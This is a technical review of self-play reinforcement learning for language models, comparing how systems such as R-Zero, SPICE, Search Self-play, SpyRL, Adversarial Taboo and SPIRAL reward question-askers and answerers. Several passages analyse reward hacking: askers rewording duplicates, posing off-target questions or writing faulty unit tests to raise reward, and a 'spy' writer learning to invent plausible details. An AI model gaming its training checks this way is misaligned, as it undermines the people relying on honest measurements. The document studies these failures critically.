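Once an asker finds a question with a high reward, it can earn the same reward again by changing a few words. Each copy will have an acceptable pass rate, but a batch of near-identical questions teaches the answerer little more than one of them would. Chu and colleagues therefore subtract a repetition penalty from the asker's reward, using a penalty taken from Huang and colleagues.

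The penalty relies on BLEU, a measure of how many short sequences of words two texts share. Questions that are similar enough by this measure form a cluster, and each question in it loses

r = λ × (questions in the cluster) / (questions in the batch)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. There is also a format check, which requires the asker to put its question between the right tags so that the program can extract it. With m as the average grade, the full reward in J-Zero is

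- max(0, 1 − m − r) if the question passes the format check;
- −1 − r if it fails.

Suppose λ is 1, the batch has eight questions, and the answers to one of them get an average grade of 0.3. If no other question resembles it, the penalty is 1/8 and the reward is 0.575. If it belongs to a cluster of three, the penalty is 3/8 and the reward is 0.325. If all eight questions are near copies, the penalty is 1 and the reward is 0. Under this scheme, a badly formatted question always earns less than a well-formatted one, whereas in R-Zero it earns 0, the same as a well-formatted question that is too easy.

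Huang and colleagues found that removing the penalty from R-Zero lowered a 4B model's average mathematics score from 48.1 to 45.8 after one round. The score was 44.4 with an untrained asker, so most of the benefit of training the asker seems to depend on the penalty.

Zhao and colleagues had less success with extra rewards in Absolute Zero. Rewarding the asker for programs that differed from the examples in its instructions, and for unusual inputs and outputs, made no significant difference to performance. The final system also leaves out rewards for more complex code. Absolute Zero already shows the asker earlier tasks and tells it to write something different, so a diversity reward may add less. Replacing those earlier tasks with a fixed prompt lowered the overall average from 46.8 to 43.8, about twice the drop from not training the asker.

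A penalty based on shared words misses questions that pose the same problem in different words. "What is 17 times 23?" and "An orchard has 17 rows of 23 trees. How many trees are there?" require the same calculation but share few words. The penalty in R-Zero and J-Zero also compares questions only within a batch, so the asker can repeat an old question in a later batch. Basing the reward on the pass rate partly discourages this, because a question earns less once the answerer has learned to solve it, but the asker can still reuse a question that the answerer keeps getting right about half the time.

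### What the pass rate leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate pass rate doesn't measure whether a question is worth answering. A program that reverses a string, deletes every third letter and counts the remaining vowels may have the same pass rate, one half, as a program that finds the shortest route through a network. Every formula in the table would then give the two the same reward. People usually supply the missing judgment in other ways, such as naming a topic in the asker's instructions. Yu and colleagues describe an extra reward for resemblance to human-written questions, but the formula they print doesn't include it. Their system does show the asker up to five human examples before it writes.

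A pass rate near one half also doesn't show that a question is valid. For example, the answer to "How many days are there from Monday to Friday?" is four or five, depending on whether one counts both ends. If five of ten attempts give each answer, R-Zero gives the question the highest possible uncertainty reward, 1. Huang and colleagues argue that very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or badly posed question, and they train the answerer only on questions where three to seven of the ten attempts agree. This filter removes questions with many competing answers, but it keeps a question with two equally popular readings, because about five attempts agree.

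Errors in the marks carry over into the asker's reward. If the model makes the same mistake in all ten attempts, p is 1 and the asker earns nothing, even though the question exposed a real weakness. Such errors are common when the model votes on its own answers. In R-Zero, the share of majority answers that GPT-4o confirmed fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

Tests that the asker writes can have a similar effect. For programming questions, Chen and colleagues have the asker write five unit tests and give it a reward of 1 if the answerer's program passes some but not all of them. This can reward the asker for writing a faulty test. If the program is correct, the asker earns 0 when all five tests are correct, but 1 when a mistake in one test makes the program fail it.

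When a judge grades the answers, a low average grade may mean that the answers are poor or that the judge gives good answers low grades. J-Zero's asker earns the same reward in both cases. Selecting questions by how much their answers' grades vary doesn't distinguish these cases, because an inconsistent judge can give very different grades to answers of equal quality.

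## Can a text that only the asker sees supply the answer?

A document can sometimes supply the answer key for a question about Roman history, as Python can for a question about a program. Suppose the asker reads a passage that dates Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon to 49 BC and writes the question "In what year did Caesar cross the Rubicon?" The answerer sees the question but not the passage, and a program compares the answerer's reply with the date in the passage. The asker and answerer are copies of the same model and learned the same things in pretraining, but for this question the passage gives the asker information that the answerer lacks. Because the key comes from the passage, the score doesn't depend on either copy's opinion.

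The answer has to exist before the question. Designers either give the asker a document and let it choose an answer from the text, or give it the answer and have it search for facts that lead to that answer.

### Questions from a hidden document

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the National University of Singapore, gives the asker passages from 20,000 web documents, half on mathematics and half on general subjects. For each passage, the asker writes either a multiple-choice question with four options or a free-form question with a short answer, such as a whole number, a formula or a phrase of at most three words. Its instructions require every question to make sense without the passage and every free-form question to have exactly one correct answer.

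One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and explains that the Sun and Moon must look equally large for a solar eclipse. At step 50 of training, the asker asked only for the Moon's diameter. By step 480, it described an alien planet with perfect eclipses, a star the size of the Sun and a moon the size of ours 374,000 km away, and asked how far away the star was. The answerer has to set the ratio of diameter to distance equal for both bodies, which gives about 149.7 million km. The nearest option is 149.6 million km, because the asker had built the new problem backwards from the distance between the Earth and the Sun in the passage.

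A program grades the answerer's final answer against the asker's. The asker's reward for a valid question is listed earlier under SPICE. For an invalid question, the reward is −0.1 (Yu and colleagues give it as 0). Liu and colleagues subtract the mean from each reward, as in GRPO, but don't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward stay small.

"Valid" means only that a program can extract a properly formatted question and answer. No separate check compares the answer with the passage, so if the asker misreads the passage, the key is wrong. This is more serious for multiple-choice questions, because an answerer guessing at random among four options will match even an arbitrary key 1/4 of the time on average. Over eight attempts, the asker's average reward for such a question is about 0.68, compared with only 0.04 for a free-form question that nobody can answer.

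Liu and colleagues tested the models on seven mathematics and four general reasoning benchmarks and ran the two competing systems themselves. The table shows the averages.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
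| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

Most of the smaller Qwen model's gain didn't depend on a hidden text. The model started at 35.8 and reached 40.7 when it played the same game without documents, and 43.9 with them. Self-play without documents therefore added 4.9 points, and the documents added another 3.2. The paper doesn't explain why 43.9 is a point below its main result.

The choice of documents also affects what the model learns. A model trained only on the mathematical documents averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, while one trained on the general documents averaged 44.4 and 37.0. Whoever selects the documents largely determines what Schaul calls coverage.

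Liu and colleagues also compared several rewards for the asker. The model scored 44.9 with their reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's, which seems to support rewarding a pass rate near one half. But the eleven benchmark scores listed for Absolute Zero's reward are identical to those of the complete Absolute Zero system, which uses Python and no documents, so the comparison with Absolute Zero may not isolate the effect of the reward.

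### Starting from a given answer

In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained search agents, which are models that can query a search engine, read the results and search again. The engine covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The asker receives an answer and has to find a question that leads to it. The 50,000 answers came from public training sets, without their questions. The subtitle's "without supervision" is therefore slightly overstated, since existing datasets determined what the questions would be about.

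In one game the given answer was "Castle Drogo". The asker searched and found that the castle's architect, Edwin Lutyens, had laid out the Edwardian garden at Hestercombe House with the garden designer Gertrude Jekyll. It then reversed these steps and asked which 20th-century castle in Devon was designed by the architect who had created that garden with Jekyll. The answerer searched first for the architect and then for his castle in Devon.

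The asker's reward is the question's difficulty, 1 − p, so a question that nobody solves earns the full reward. If the asker is given the answer "Castle Drogo", it could therefore cheat by asking for the capital of France, because no attempt would match the given answer.

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues test each question before the answerer attempts it. A model receives the question and the pages that the asker retrieved, but can't search. If it doesn't reply "Castle Drogo", the program discards the question. The question about France would fail, and so would one that depended on a fact the asker had made up. By default, a 32B model is used for this test even when the players are 7B models, so the game isn't strictly between copies of the same model.

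The test can pass a question that makes sense only to someone who has seen the asker's pages. If the asker has retrieved five biographies, it can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?" A model with those five pages can answer, but an answerer searching all of Wikipedia can't tell which five people to compare. Lu and colleagues therefore add pages from other games to the ones the model sees. The asker doesn't know who will appear in the added pages, so it can't rely on comparisons within its own set.

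| How Lu and colleagues tested questions | One-step benchmarks | Multi-step benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Asker's pages only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With 1 unrelated page | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| With 4 unrelated pages | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With 7 unrelated pages | 57.8 | 35.9 |

The test adds about nine points on questions that need one fact. Scores on multi-step questions vary with the number of extra pages, and with seven extra pages they fall below the score without the test. Lu and colleagues attribute that drop to confusion during the test. Some of the variation may also be due to chance, because they used at most 500 questions from each benchmark.

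A question that fails the checks earns 0. Lu and colleagues also tried a reward of −0.1, but the asker's output became more and more random until it produced almost no valid questions. SPICE uses the same penalty and did not collapse, possibly because it compares each question's reward with the mean of a group, whereas Lu and colleagues train the asker on the raw reward of a single question. With a raw reward, a penalty makes that question less likely without making any better one more likely.

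Self-play raised the average score of an instruction-tuned 7B Qwen2.5 model on seven benchmarks from 41.5 to 49.5. Training only the answerer raised it to 44.2. The version without instruction tuning rose from 22.3 to 48.7, but some of that gain probably came from learning to use the search tool and the answer format. Search-R1, which had already been trained on human-written search questions, gained only 1.8 points.

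### Learning from the route to the answer

An asker can use a document or a search engine without being given a list of answers. In *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), a system from Meta and the University of Illinois, the asker starts from a passage, searches for related ones, and writes both the question and its answer. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the asker earns 1 if exactly one of five attempts to answer the question matches its answer, 0.25 if four do, and 0 if none or all do. Its instructions require it to support every step with a passage. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that these measures reduce wrong and ambiguous answers but don't eliminate them. For example, the asker still earns 1 if its answer is wrong and exactly one of the five attempts gives the same wrong answer.

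The self-taught 3B model averaged 32.6% over the same seven benchmarks, against 32.7% for a Search-R1 model of the same size. The 7B models averaged 37.2% and 38.4%, respectively. At both sizes, the self-taught model scored higher on all three one-step benchmarks, but it scored lower in seven of the eight multi-step comparisons. Training on generated questions apparently worked almost as well overall as training on human-written ones, but it was less effective for learning to connect several facts.

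GRPO gives each attempt a single mark, which is a particular problem for search agents because training on a failed attempt makes even its useful searches less likely. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed feedback by using the record of searches and reasoning that the asker leaves while building a question. This record amounts to a solution in reverse. A third copy of the model, the teacher, sees both the question and the record, but the answerer sees only the question.

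The answerer writes an attempt, and the program compares the answerer's probabilities for each word or fragment of a word with the teacher's. Training moves the answerer's probabilities towards the teacher's, and also rewards correct final answers as before. In the Castle Drogo game, a teacher with the asker's record would presumably give a higher probability to a search for buildings by Lutyens. The answerer could then learn to make that search even from an attempt that ended with the wrong castle. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the answerer's, so the teacher improves too, but more slowly.

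Zhang and colleagues report that π-Play learns two to three times as efficiently as ordinary self-play. The final scores differ less. Averaged over seven benchmarks, π-Play reached 35.7, 39.6 and 40.0 with three Qwen3 models, against 35.0, 38.0 and 39.3 for Dr. Zero. About two thirds of the largest gain, 1.6 points, comes from a single benchmark, Bamboogle, where π-Play answered nine more of the 125 questions correctly. The teacher also depends on the asker's record, so if the asker made a mistake, the teacher may guide the answerer word by word into the same one.

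### When the source has one of two right answers

Suppose the asker reads an article about how Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus, and writes the question "Which mathematician invented calculus?" with "Leibniz" as the answer key. Isaac Newton developed calculus independently, so the answerer might reply "Newton" in four of eight attempts and "Leibniz" in the other four. The "Newton" attempts earn 0, and training makes a valid answer less likely. The pass rate of one half gives SPICE's asker the maximum reward, which encourages more questions of this kind. The test in Search Self-play wouldn't help, because a model that has only the pages about Leibniz will reply "Leibniz", and four unrelated pages are unlikely to mention Newton.

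Lu and colleagues found a real case of this. Given the answer "Otis Williams", the asker wrote only "Temptations singer" as its question, although the Motown group The Temptations has had many singers. Williams is the obvious choice for a model that has only the asker's pages. In two attempts with the full search engine, one answer was David Ruffin and the other was Williams, and only Williams matched the key.

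A more precise question would solve the problem, such as "Who published the first paper on calculus, in 1684?" Lu and colleagues instruct the asker to write questions with a single answer. Their test checks whether the pages lead to the given answer, but it doesn't check for other pages that lead to a different one.

The source may also be wrong, and testing a question against that source can't reveal the error. A rare mistake does little harm in SPICE. If a passage misprints a date and no attempt reproduces the misprint, all eight attempts get 0, so the answerer learns nothing from them and the asker gets almost no reward. Common mistakes do more harm. Suppose a document repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and half the attempts repeat it. The question then appears to have the ideal difficulty, and training reinforces the myth. Outdated sources cause a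 similar problem. For example, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia still lists Elizabeth II as the British monarch.

Liu and colleagues say that the documents prevent hallucination, the invention of false facts. A more cautious claim is that the answer key reflects what somebody wrote, provided the asker read the document correctly.

### Two wordings of one answer

Even with a correct key, the scoring method must include a way to decide whether a reply matches it. In another of Lu and colleagues' games, the given answer was "Roger (alien)", a character in the cartoon *American Dad!*, and the answerer replied "Roger". A program that compares the two letter by letter would mark this reply wrong.

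SPICE accepts that risk. Its checking program recognises equivalent mathematical expressions but requires an exact match for other answers, which is one reason to keep those answers short. Lu and colleagues instead use a language model as a judge. It receives the question, the reply and the given answer, and responds "Correct" or "Wrong". This is much easier than judging a reply without an answer key, because the judge only has to decide whether two short phrases mean the same thing.

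The judge can still make mistakes. Otis Williams's birth name was Otis Miles Jr., and a judge without that information might reject the name. Under its instructions, a reply also passes if it includes the given answer and no conflicting information. Whether "Newton and Leibniz" passes as an answer to the calculus question depends on whether the judge treats the two names as conflicting.

Short answers also limit what the asker can ask. A document may give three causes for the fall of the Roman Republic, but a good reply could defend a fourth. For such questions, *SCOPE* replaces the hidden answer with a rubric.

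### Hiding who saw the whole text

A game about open-ended writing can instead hide which player saw an incomplete text. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes SpyRL, a game in which five players, all using the same model, summarise a report or write a story from a prompt. Four see the whole text, while the fifth, the "spy", sees a version with one continuous 20% stretch masked. All five then read the results and vote on who the spy is. The program chose the spy, so it can mark every vote right or wrong with certainty.

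The writers' rewards depend on how many votes they receive. If m is a writer's number of votes and a is the average for the four writers who saw the whole text, then

- the spy earns −β(m − a);
- each of the others earns (β/4)(s − a) − λ(m − a), where s is the spy's number of votes.

The settings β and λ control the strength of the two terms. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and one other writer gets two. Then a is 0.5. The spy earns −2.5, the wrongly suspected writer earns −0.875 and the remaining three writers earn 1.125 each, so the rewards add up to zero.

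Wang and colleagues describe the voting outcomes as "fully verifiable rewards", but this is true only of the rewards for voting. The wrongly suspected writer earns less because its text looked deficient to two players, and no record can confirm that it was deficient. In a comment in their pseudocode, Wang and colleagues call the writers' rewards "non-verifiable". Still, the voters learn from a known fact, and a text based on incomplete information will often be worse. In 100 games for each task, texts that received more votes tended to rank lower when GPT-4o compared their quality.

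Ten doctoral students ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model wrote each story. They ranked the trained 4B model's story above the untrained model's for 80% of the prompts in one collection and 85% in another. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on scores that GPT-4o gave according to rubrics, at a cost of about $900. SpyRL won 48.9% and 48.2% of its comparisons with this rubric-trained model when GPT-4o chose the better story, so the two were about equal.

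The game also trains the spy, which scores higher when nobody notices that a fifth of its report is missing. It can achieve this by inventing plausible details, a bad habit in a model that writes summaries. The votes also can't expose a mistake that all the players share. If all five essays blamed the fall of the Roman Republic on the same imaginary famine, the players would have no reason to suspect one writer more than another because of it.

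## Can the rules of the game decide who won?

In SpyRL, a program can mark the votes because it chose the spy, but it can't mark the texts. Some conversation games avoid this problem because their rules define a win so precisely that a few lines of code can determine the winner, as it can in Go. Debate isn't one of these games, because a judge has to decide who won.

### Adversarial Taboo

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on a two-player game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker receives a secret word and tries to make the defender say it unknowingly, while the defender tries to work out the word.

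- The attacker wins if the defender says the word in passing or announces a wrong guess.
- The defender wins by announcing that it knows the word and naming it correctly, or if the attacker says the word.
- If neither happens within a set number of turns (five in the self-play training), the game is a tie.

The program has the secret word, so it only has to search the conversation for that word and its other forms, such as plurals and past tenses. In one game the secret was "momentum". The attacker asked what property keeps a ball moving in the same direction, the defender said it was momentum, and the attacker won. The search can miss related words. When the secret was "vaccine", a defender said "vaccination" and the game went on, apparently because that word wasn't on the list of forms.

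Cheng and colleagues used two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Neither model followed the rules reliably, so both were first trained to imitate the winner's moves in games that GPT-4 had played against itself. Each model then played against a copy of itself in three rounds, with secrets from a list of about 50,000 common words. The winner's total reward was 1 and the loser's was −1, with later turns receiving a larger share. Cheng and colleagues trained only on the winners' moves, because using the losers' moves made training unstable and could damage the model's general language ability. They also mixed in ordinary instruction data to protect that ability.

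The table gives the geometric mean of each model's scores on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Imitating GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then instruction data only | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

Self-play training included instruction data, so its results should be compared with the third row. One round of self-play scored only 0.5 and 0.3 points higher than that row, and three rounds scored 1.4 and 1.0 points higher. The later rounds also included more instruction data, but repeated training on that data alone brought no steady improvement. Self-play therefore probably helped, though it accounts for less than half of the total gain.

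### SPIRAL: three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with a three-card deck) and a negotiation in which two players trade resources without knowing how much the other values them. One model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. The game program scores each side only at the end, giving 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

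Some roles have an advantage, such as the first player in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the rewards for each role in each game and subtract it from each reward. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If the first player averages 0.4, its wins count for 0.6 and its losses for −1.4. The second player then averages −0.4, so its wins count for 1.4. Without this correction, the model stopped reasoning before its moves. Its text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

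For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The scores are averages over eight mathematics, science and general knowledge benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitating winning games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
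| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on average for all five models. Training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, raised the 4B model's score to 43.4 and accounted for most of its gain. But only base models, which had no instruction tuning, made large gains. The two models that had already received further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

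The base models may have learned, in part, to give answers in the required format. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. A model that plays worse than chance is probably losing some games through illegal or unreadable moves.

Random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, so Liu and colleagues also trained a model against an opponent that moved at random. Training collapsed, which suggests that uninformative wins and losses weren't enough to produce the gains. Two fixed language models made better opponents, but progress levelled off once the learner had found their weaknesses.

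### Does skill at the game carry over?

A model could become good at tic-tac-toe without becoming better at anything else. As evidence that the training does carry over, Liu and colleagues cite the model's benchmark scores and an analysis of its reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are consistent with reasoning habits transferring from games to mathematics, but they don't show that those habits caused the higher scores.

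A later test had more mixed results. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same three games but first trained each model to imitate Qwen3-32B playing them. As a control, they also trained models to imitate Qwen3-32B's solutions to problems unrelated to games. The scores below are averages over 13 benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitating games | Imitation, then self-play | Imitating non-game solutions |
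|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 53.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Self-play after imitation added between 0.2 and 1.9 points. Neither stage helped Mistral-Nemo, although training on solutions to non-game problems raised its score by more than ten points. The benefit therefore depends on the model, and practice on other reasoning problems can work as well or better. The experiment isn't an exact replication of SPIRAL, though, because imitation may already have taught the models much of what they would have learned from self-play.

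Li and colleagues also removed the reasoning from the imitated games, leaving only the moves. The 4B model's score then fell to 28.8 in a version with many more games, far below its starting point. Its gains from imitation thus came from the larger model's written reasoning, not from learning which moves to play.

Training on a wider variety of games improved transfer. Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 new games in which fixed code assigns the rewards. A second model implemented each game from its description, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions produced different results. The 4B model reached 59.1 after imitating recorded games from four families, and 63.5 after imitating the same number from 23 families. This supports Schaul's proposal to use many narrow games. Self-play on the larger collection, with a new way of estimating the expected reward, raised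 the scores from imitation by 0.3 to 2.8 points.

*Stratagem* (2026) argues that a reward for winning can't distinguish reasoning that works elsewhere from habits that only work in the game. Its method multiplies each advantage by a measure of how well the reasoning should transfer. The rules of tic-tac-toe can't supply that measure, so the method loses some of the certainty that made the game attractive.

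The case that training on these games leads to more useful answers is weaker still. The benchmarks in all these experiments have answer keys, and good scores on them don't show that a model has become better at explaining why the Roman Republic fell. Taboo may even teach models to be unhelpful. The defender who correctly answered "momentum" lost, and would have done better to avoid the question. Cheng and colleagues warn that models could learn to bluff or cheat in such games, and say they haven't studied this sufficiently.

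### Winning in a circle

Self-play also relies on the assumption that if each new version of a player beats the one before it, the latest version will beat all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), by David Balduzzi and colleagues, calls this assumption transitivity and shows that it fails in cyclic games.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. If a player always chooses rock, its successor learns to choose paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. Each version beats its predecessor every time, yet after three rounds of training the player is back where it started. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, such cycles often arise in games where players move simultaneously or have hidden information, such as poker. Kuhn poker, SPIRAL's negotiation game and Taboo all involve hidden information.

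In Taboo, an attacker who asks direct questions might beat a defender who answers them plainly but lose to one who guesses early. An attacker who plants misleading clues could trick the early guesser into a wrong guess, but would seldom get the plain defender to say the word. Training could cycle through these styles without producing a better player.

A model's win rate against a recent copy of itself can't establish that it is improving. At three points in training, SPIRAL's model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the opponent remained challenging, but a model that had stopped improving, or was cycling through the same strategies, could have similar win rates.

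Outside opponents are a better test because they don't change with the learner. Averaged over six games, three of them new to the model, the win rate of SPIRAL's model against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 18.7% to 59.5%. However, an instruction-tuned model without the game training already won 57.6%. In Pig Dice, one of the new games, the base model won 0.2%, the instruction-tuned model 97.6% and SPIRAL's model 99.8%. A large part of the rise may therefore reflect a basic ability to follow instructions.

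Cheng and colleagues tested their Taboo players against GPT-4, and the win rate rose with each round of training. They also had versions from different rounds play each other, which could reveal a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. They found that the defender kept improving, but three rounds are too few to rule out a longer cycle. If the purpose is better reasoning, a cycle need not matter as long as scores outside the game keep rising.

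### Scoring a question by what it reveals

A win or loss is weak evidence of how useful each question was. In 20 Questions, the answerer knows a secret and the asker tries to identify it with yes/no questions. An asker that wins on its eighteenth question may have wasted the first ten. Information gain measures how much each question reduces uncertainty about the secret, so each question gets its own score.

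*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) measures the uncertainty among N equally likely secrets as log₂ N bits. The gain from a reply is the uncertainty before it minus the uncertainty after it. If "yes" would leave k secrets and "no" would leave N − k, then the average gain to expect from the question is

expected gain = log₂ N − [(k/N) log₂ k + ((N − k)/N) log₂(N − k)]

With 16 equally likely secrets, the uncertainty is 4 bits. A question that splits them 8 and 8 leaves 8 secrets, or 3 bits, whatever the reply, so it gains 1 bit. Four questions that each halve the remaining secrets are enough to identify the right one. A question that splits them 15 and 1, such as a guess at one particular secret, leaves 15 secrets with probability 15/16 and one with probability 1/16. The expected remaining uncertainty is (15/16) × 3.907 + (1/16) × 0, or about 3.66 bits, so the expected gain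 is about 0.34 bits.

A correct guess at the start would gain all 4 bits, but only by luck. Rewarding the expected gain rather than the actual gain avoids giving such a guess four times the score of a question that halves the list. Informative questions were also associated with shorter games in *GuessingGame* (2025), where a one-standard-deviation increase in one measure of information gain corresponded to a 43% reduction in expected game length.

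Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5 models with such a reward. A real game of 20 Questions has no list of 16 secrets, so the asker writes its own list of plausible ones and drops those that conflict with earlier replies. It then estimates, for each remaining candidate, the probability p that the reply would be "yes". The reward for the question is

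H(average of p) − average of H(p)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes/no reply. If p is 1 for half the candidates and 0 for the rest, the reward is 1 bit. A vague question such as "Is it interesting?" might have p = 0.5 for every candidate. Its reply would be just as uncertain, but both terms would be 1 and the reward would be 0.

The asker also gets 5 for a correct guess and −1 for any other question. Hartmann and colleagues added the information reward only halfway through training, because the model rarely made specific guesses at first. On animals and plants, two categories absent from training, the 7B model more than doubled its success rate, while the 14B model improved by 4.2 and 1.8 points. Accuracy on a test of medical questioning rose only slightly, from 46.7% to 47.6% for the 7B model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the 14B model. Hartmann and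 colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work.

The information reward also depends on the asker's list of candidates. If the secret is a beetle and every candidate is a mammal, a question that divides the mammals evenly earns the full reward even if it doesn't help identify the beetle. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) uses the actual secret instead. It measures the probability b that the asker assigns to the secret before and after each reply. The question's reward is proportional to log(b after / b before), or 0 if the probability falls, so a rise from 1% to 4% earns as much as one from 10% to 40%.

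On 433 new secrets, their 4B model succeeded in 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% for a model rewarded only at the end of the game and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. Part of that lead may come from its calculating a separate advantage for each turn, which the comparison method didn't do. Hartmann and colleagues object that a change in the probability of one secret may not reflect a real gain in information.

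### Who checks the replies?

All these scores require a secret that the program knows. If the secret is a number from 1 to 16, the program can also answer "Is it greater than 8?" without error, but it can't answer "Is it bigger than a car?" about an arbitrary object. In both experiments, a larger language model that knows the secret gives the replies, so these games aren't strictly self-play. A wrong reply could lead the asker to rule out the secret and make a good question look useless.

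The secret must also be short enough for code to recognise. In *Re-Search* (2026), the secret is the solution that a published paper proposes for a research problem. The asker sees only the problem, and a model that has read the paper answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". With three possible replies, each question can reveal at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. Code can't match different wordings of the same solution, so three judge models compare each attempt with the paper's solution.

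## Can the model's agreement with itself replace an answer key?

A model can also produce its own answer key by voting. The answerer attempts a question many times, a program counts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the key. This key is a pseudo-label, meaning an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. Attempts that match it earn 1 and all others earn 0. This agreement reward requires only answers that a program can compare, while the scores in Absolute Zero require Python, those in SPICE require a document, and those in Taboo require a secret word.

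The asker could instead supply an answer with each question. Chen and colleagues reject this because the asker and answerer are the same model, so there is no reason to trust the asker's answer over the answerer's. A vote at least combines several attempts. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which the most common answer was right more often than a single attempt.

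### Two questions with the same accuracy

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and gives each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. Ten attempts might include four correct answers and six different wrong ones. The correct answer then wins the vote, and GRPO gives the correct attempts an advantage of +1.22 and the others −0.82, the same as with a true answer key. The correct answer wins outright about 80% of the time with ten attempts, and almost always with a hundred.

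On another problem, the model is again right 40% of the time, but half of its attempts drop the same minus sign and reach the same wrong answer. Ten attempts might include four correct answers, five with the dropped minus sign and one other mistake. The wrong answer then wins, so its five attempts get an advantage of +1, while the other five, including all the correct ones, get −1. More attempts make this worse, because the correct answer wins outright by luck about 30% of the time with ten attempts, but only about 13% with a hundred.

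R-Zero's question filter would keep both problems, because four and five agreeing attempts out of ten are within its limits.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate where repeated voting leads. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If the most common answer has probability p, and training continued with that answer as the key until nothing more could be gained, its new probability would be

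p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, the answer with the lost minus sign would rise from 50% to 73%, then to 88% and 95% if the procedure were repeated. The correct answer would fall from 40% to 22%, 10% and 4%. A real update goes only part of the way. But if the same answer keeps winning and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result, which holds whether the favoured answer is right or wrong.

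### One topic and four attempts

Self-Questioning Language Models (Chen et al., ICLR 2026) starts from a single instruction that names a topic, such as a request for a three-digit arithmetic problem. The answerer attempts each question four times, and its most common answer is used as the answer key.

Voting doesn't work for programming problems, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Instead, the asker writes five unit tests, and the answerer's reward is the fraction that its program passes.

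The table shows the percentage of test questions that a 3B Qwen2.5 model answered correctly. Chen and colleagues used the coder variant for the programming problems, which come from the competition site Codeforces.

| Training | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward for format only | 82.6 | 55.3 | not applicable |
| Self-play, untrained asker | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
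| Self-play, trained asker | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |

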